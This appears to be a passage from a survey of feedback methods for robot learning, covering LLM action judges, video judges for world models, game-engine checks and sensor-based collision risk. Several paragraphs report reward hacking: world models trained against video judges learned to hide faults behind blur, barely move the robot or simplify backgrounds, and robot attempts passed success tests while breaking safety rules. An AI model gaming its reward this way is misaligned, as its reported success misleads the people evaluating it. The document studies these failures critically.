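Language models judge actions much better in simple games than in robot control. In one type of test in *How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?*, Li and Zhong (2025) asked models which of two actions would do more to complete a task. They compared the answers with those of an expert policy, not a person. DeepSeek R1 was right every time in a small grid game and 89% of the time in a game about gathering and crafting materials, but only 56% of the time when the task was lifting an object with a simulated robot arm.

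Some of this drop came from how the researchers presented the scene. R1 received the positions of the arm and the object as text, and models often miscalculated where a movement would take the arm. Vision-language models that received a camera image instead were right 70–82% of the time. However, images did not help them give more detailed feedback. None of them could reliably choose the right movement from a list, and they were at best 62% accurate at deciding whether a single movement was correct.

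These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at controlling an arm. Tests on generated video show how well some of the newest models recognise physical mistakes.

### Judging videos of robots that never moved

Producing rollouts on real robots is slow, so some developers generate them with world models, which predict what a camera would see if a robot attempted a task. If the predictions were accurate, people and reward models could judge thousands of attempts without using a robot. But a generated video can show impossible events, such as an object rising while the gripper closes on empty space.

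In *WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), four annotators with robotics experience judged about 2,000 generated videos. They answered seven yes-or-no questions about each video, such as whether solid objects passed through each other and whether the robot followed its instruction. GPT-6 Astra wrote explanations for the faults they found, and the annotators checked these explanations. After filtering, over 12,000 ratings remained. The researchers used most of them to train an automatic judge and kept 1,400 for testing.

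The trained judge matched 73.7% of the test ratings, compared with 71.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 66.8% for GPT-6 Astra, neither of which had this training. A small model trained on a modest number of human ratings can therefore slightly outperform much larger general models. All three scores may be too high, because the researchers discarded ratings whose explanations were wrong, which could have removed some of the faults hardest for a model to recognise.

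The trained judge's advantage was greater in direct comparisons. It chose the video that people preferred in 39 of 50 pairs from world models represented in its training data, and in 38 of 50 from other world models. The best rival video judge on each set chose correctly in 25 and 28 pairs. The trained judge was least accurate about contact (69.5% of ratings correct) and about how objects move and stay supported (65.8%). All 13 world models in the benchmark also did worst in these two areas, according to the judge's scores. Chu and colleagues have not yet used the judge to train a world model, so its resistance to over-optimisation is unknown.

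In *ReWorld*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a world model against an automatic judge, a reward model that had learned from AI feedback. GPT-4o scored videos for physical realism, the plausibility of the robot's motion, task completion and visual quality. They turned the scores into about 235,000 preference pairs, choosing pairs that differed mainly in one of the four qualities, and trained a separate part of the reward model for each quality. Five experts then scored 300 videos as a check. The reward model agreed with 85.3% of their preferences overall, but with only 79.1% on physical realism, the lowest of the four.

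The experts' videos came from a collection of recorded robot tasks, so the check provides little evidence that the reward model can detect impossible events in generated videos. After training against it, the world model's overall score on the researchers' benchmark rose from 54.4 to 61.9 out of 100. GPT-4o also produced those scores, so part of the gain may come from the world model learning to make videos that GPT-4o rates highly. Having people compare the videos would distinguish this from a real improvement in physics.

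A poor judge can reward bad videos during training. In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained robot world models against two general-purpose video judges. Some videos scored well because blur or shadow hid their physical faults, because the robot barely moved, or because the background had become simpler. Others broke physical laws while appearing to follow the instruction.

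Their alternative uses a vision-language model that describes a video before it is given the task, so that the task is less likely to bias the description. The model then lists what the task requires, checks each requirement against particular frames, and uses point-tracking software to examine doubtful cases. The reward is zero if the task failed or an essential step isn't visible. This prevents good picture quality from compensating for failure, which could happen when a judge averaged several scores.

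### Game engines with human acceptance

Some physical properties can be checked without a learned judge. In a video game, the engine is the software that runs the simulated world. It can calculate whether two objects overlap, whether a stack falls over and whether a character can reach the exit. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Game Development as a Verifiable Trajectory Data Engine*, combine these checks with a person's final decision in a method called reinforcement learning with human-engine verification (RLHEV). It looks for the scene that maximises

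human acceptance − sum of (weight × penalty) over the engine's measurements,

among scenes that pass every mandatory test. Human acceptance is usually 1 or 0, and a penalty is zero when the engine finds no fault of that kind.

Suppose a generated kitchen passes the mandatory tests but a chair slightly overlaps a table, for a weighted penalty of 0.1. The kitchen scores 0.9 if the developer accepts it. A kitchen without any overlaps scores 0 if the developer rejects it, perhaps because it doesn't look like the design. A kitchen that fails to load is ruled out however good its design is. The developer only needs to look at scenes that work, so the same number of human judgements covers more generated scenes.

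Zhou and colleagues trained models to assess and generate edits to scenes in the Unity game engine, using engine checks and human acceptance as feedback. In the assessment task, the best of eight runs with both kinds of feedback was right on 66.5% of 200 examples, 12 percentage points more than the best alternative. In the generation task, average quality was 0.820 with both kinds of feedback and 0.793 with engine checks alone. Human acceptance therefore helped, but the gain in generation was small, and reporting the best of several runs overstates the accuracy of a typical run in the assessment task.

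The method builds scenes and does not control robots. When the researchers added its output to the training data for simulated agents, the agents' performance improved by 0.8% to 48% on three benchmarks. A game engine only approximates real physics, so a stack of plates that stands in Unity might fall in a real kitchen.

### Sensors and collisions

For a moving robot, sensors can provide feedback directly. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot crossing a ten-metre square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. At each step, the robot used a learned model of its surroundings to predict the results of 50 possible sequences of movements. It chose the sequence with the lowest cost:

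cost = final distance from the goal + weight × risk.

Without a risk term, 26% of runs ended in a collision. Wang compared four ways of measuring risk.

| Measure of risk | Collisions at weight 1 | Collisions at weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the robot's own model | 30% | 34% |
| Collision predictor trained on past runs | 16% | 14% |
| Predicted time to collision | 12% | 11% |
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 4% | 1% |

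Penalising uncertainty made the robot less safe, because its predictions were often most certain close to an obstacle. The two best measures used distances from a laser sensor and needed no human labels. The collision predictor is a small reward model trained on recorded crashes instead of people's preferences. Crashes can be simulated as often as necessary, but training on a real robot would run into the same shortage of failure examples as training the video judges.

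The experiment covers one simple kind of task with a laser sensor. Wang expects model uncertainty to work better where motion is smooth and the robot can observe everything relevant. A low collision rate is not enough by itself, since a robot can avoid most obstacles by never approaching its goal, so Wang recommends the smallest weight that meets the safety target.

### What engines and sensors leave to people

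Someone still has to set that target, decide how much delay is acceptable to reach it, and choose which events to measure. *No Free Checker* describes robot attempts that pass a programmed test of success while breaking a safety rule. The program can count these cases only if someone has also programmed the safety rule.

*Position* discusses writing such rules in a formal language that specifies what must happen and in what order. A rule that the lid must never touch the bowl would have caught the mistake that all three reward models missed, if the robot could detect the contact. Such rules are hard to write for every situation in a home, and the paper presents them as a complement to learned rewards rather than a replacement. A contact sensor can record that the lid touched the bowl and how hard, but a person has to decide whether a light tap matters.
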